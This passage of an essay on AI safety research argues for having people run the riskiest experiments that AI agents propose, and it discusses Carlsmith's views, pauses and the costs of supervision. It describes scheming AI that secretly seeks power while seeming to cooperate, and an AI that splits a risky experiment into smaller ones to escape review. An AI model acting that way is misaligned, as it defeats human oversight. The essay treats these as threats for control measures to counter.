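The calculation assumes that safety takes a fixed number of experiments, which favors the objection. Some of the hardest questions have no clear way to score an answer, and agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues stopped with time and money unspent. For conceptual work, which people judge by thinking and debate, running more experiments may not help at all. But Carlsmith hopes that AI can first do a great deal of empirical research, and that this will teach people how far to trust it with conceptual work. Human execution would slow that first stage, so it could also delay people in learning how far to trust AI with the second.

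The objection no longer holds if the same limits apply to capability research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes some way towards restricting both. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This is a much weaker requirement than having people run every experiment, but it applies to the work that makes models more capable.

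A stricter rule would be hard to enforce. An outside inspector could more easily count a company's processors than find out whether a person or an agent typed a command. A person could also technically comply with the rule by approving an agent's work in bulk. A company that restricted its own capability research would still have to worry about competitors that did not.

Slowing both kinds of research would help in a different way, by giving safety researchers more time before each new model. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important. He suggests that, with enough restraint, researchers should probably go as far as they can with the labour they trust most, which for a while would be human. But he doubts the world will manage a long global pause and thinks it unwise to rely on one. OpenAI's halts in 2026 lasted days or weeks and ended when it had new safeguards. They show that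 a company can stop, which some people had doubted, but they were far too short to replace months of automated research.

The most practical reply is to keep human execution for the riskiest experiments. Suppose the team of ten runs 50 of these by hand each week, at two hours each. That takes 100 of its 400 hours. If each agent task needs 15 minutes of supervision, the team can use the other 300 hours to supervise 1,200 tasks in sealed environments. It gives up a small part of its throughput to focus on the experiments where a mistake would do the most damage.

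The division works well because riskier experiments are often larger. Experiments that train a highly capable model, or let one act outside a sealed environment, tend to be large and slow. When an experiment takes more than about 50 GPU-hours, the processors limit this team more than the people do, so running it by hand has few drawbacks besides delay. People slow down small experiments on weak models the most, and those are also the easiest to seal. One exception is a short experiment that tests whether a model can break into other systems, which should count as risky however little computing power it uses.

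People should decide which experiments count as risky, using rules that don't depend on the AI's own description. A rule might cover any experiment that changes the AI doing the research, trains its successor, needs a network connection or tests a dangerous ability. An AI that wanted to avoid scrutiny could still split a risky experiment into smaller ones that each fall outside the rule, so the team would have to review the whole series as well as each proposal.

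The division should also depend on how much trust the AI has earned. Carlsmith discusses getting useful research from AI systems that may be scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue power while appearing to cooperate. He considers this very dangerous and acceptable, if at all, only as a temporary measure. People would need to check the work rigorously and close off the AI's other ways of causing harm. Human execution would suit this case best because it closes off several of them at once. A team could start by having people run every experiment a new model proposes, then move the safer ones to sealed agents as evidence about the model accumulates. It would need to decide in advance what evidence is enough, because the pressure to go faster will be greatest when the research is going well.
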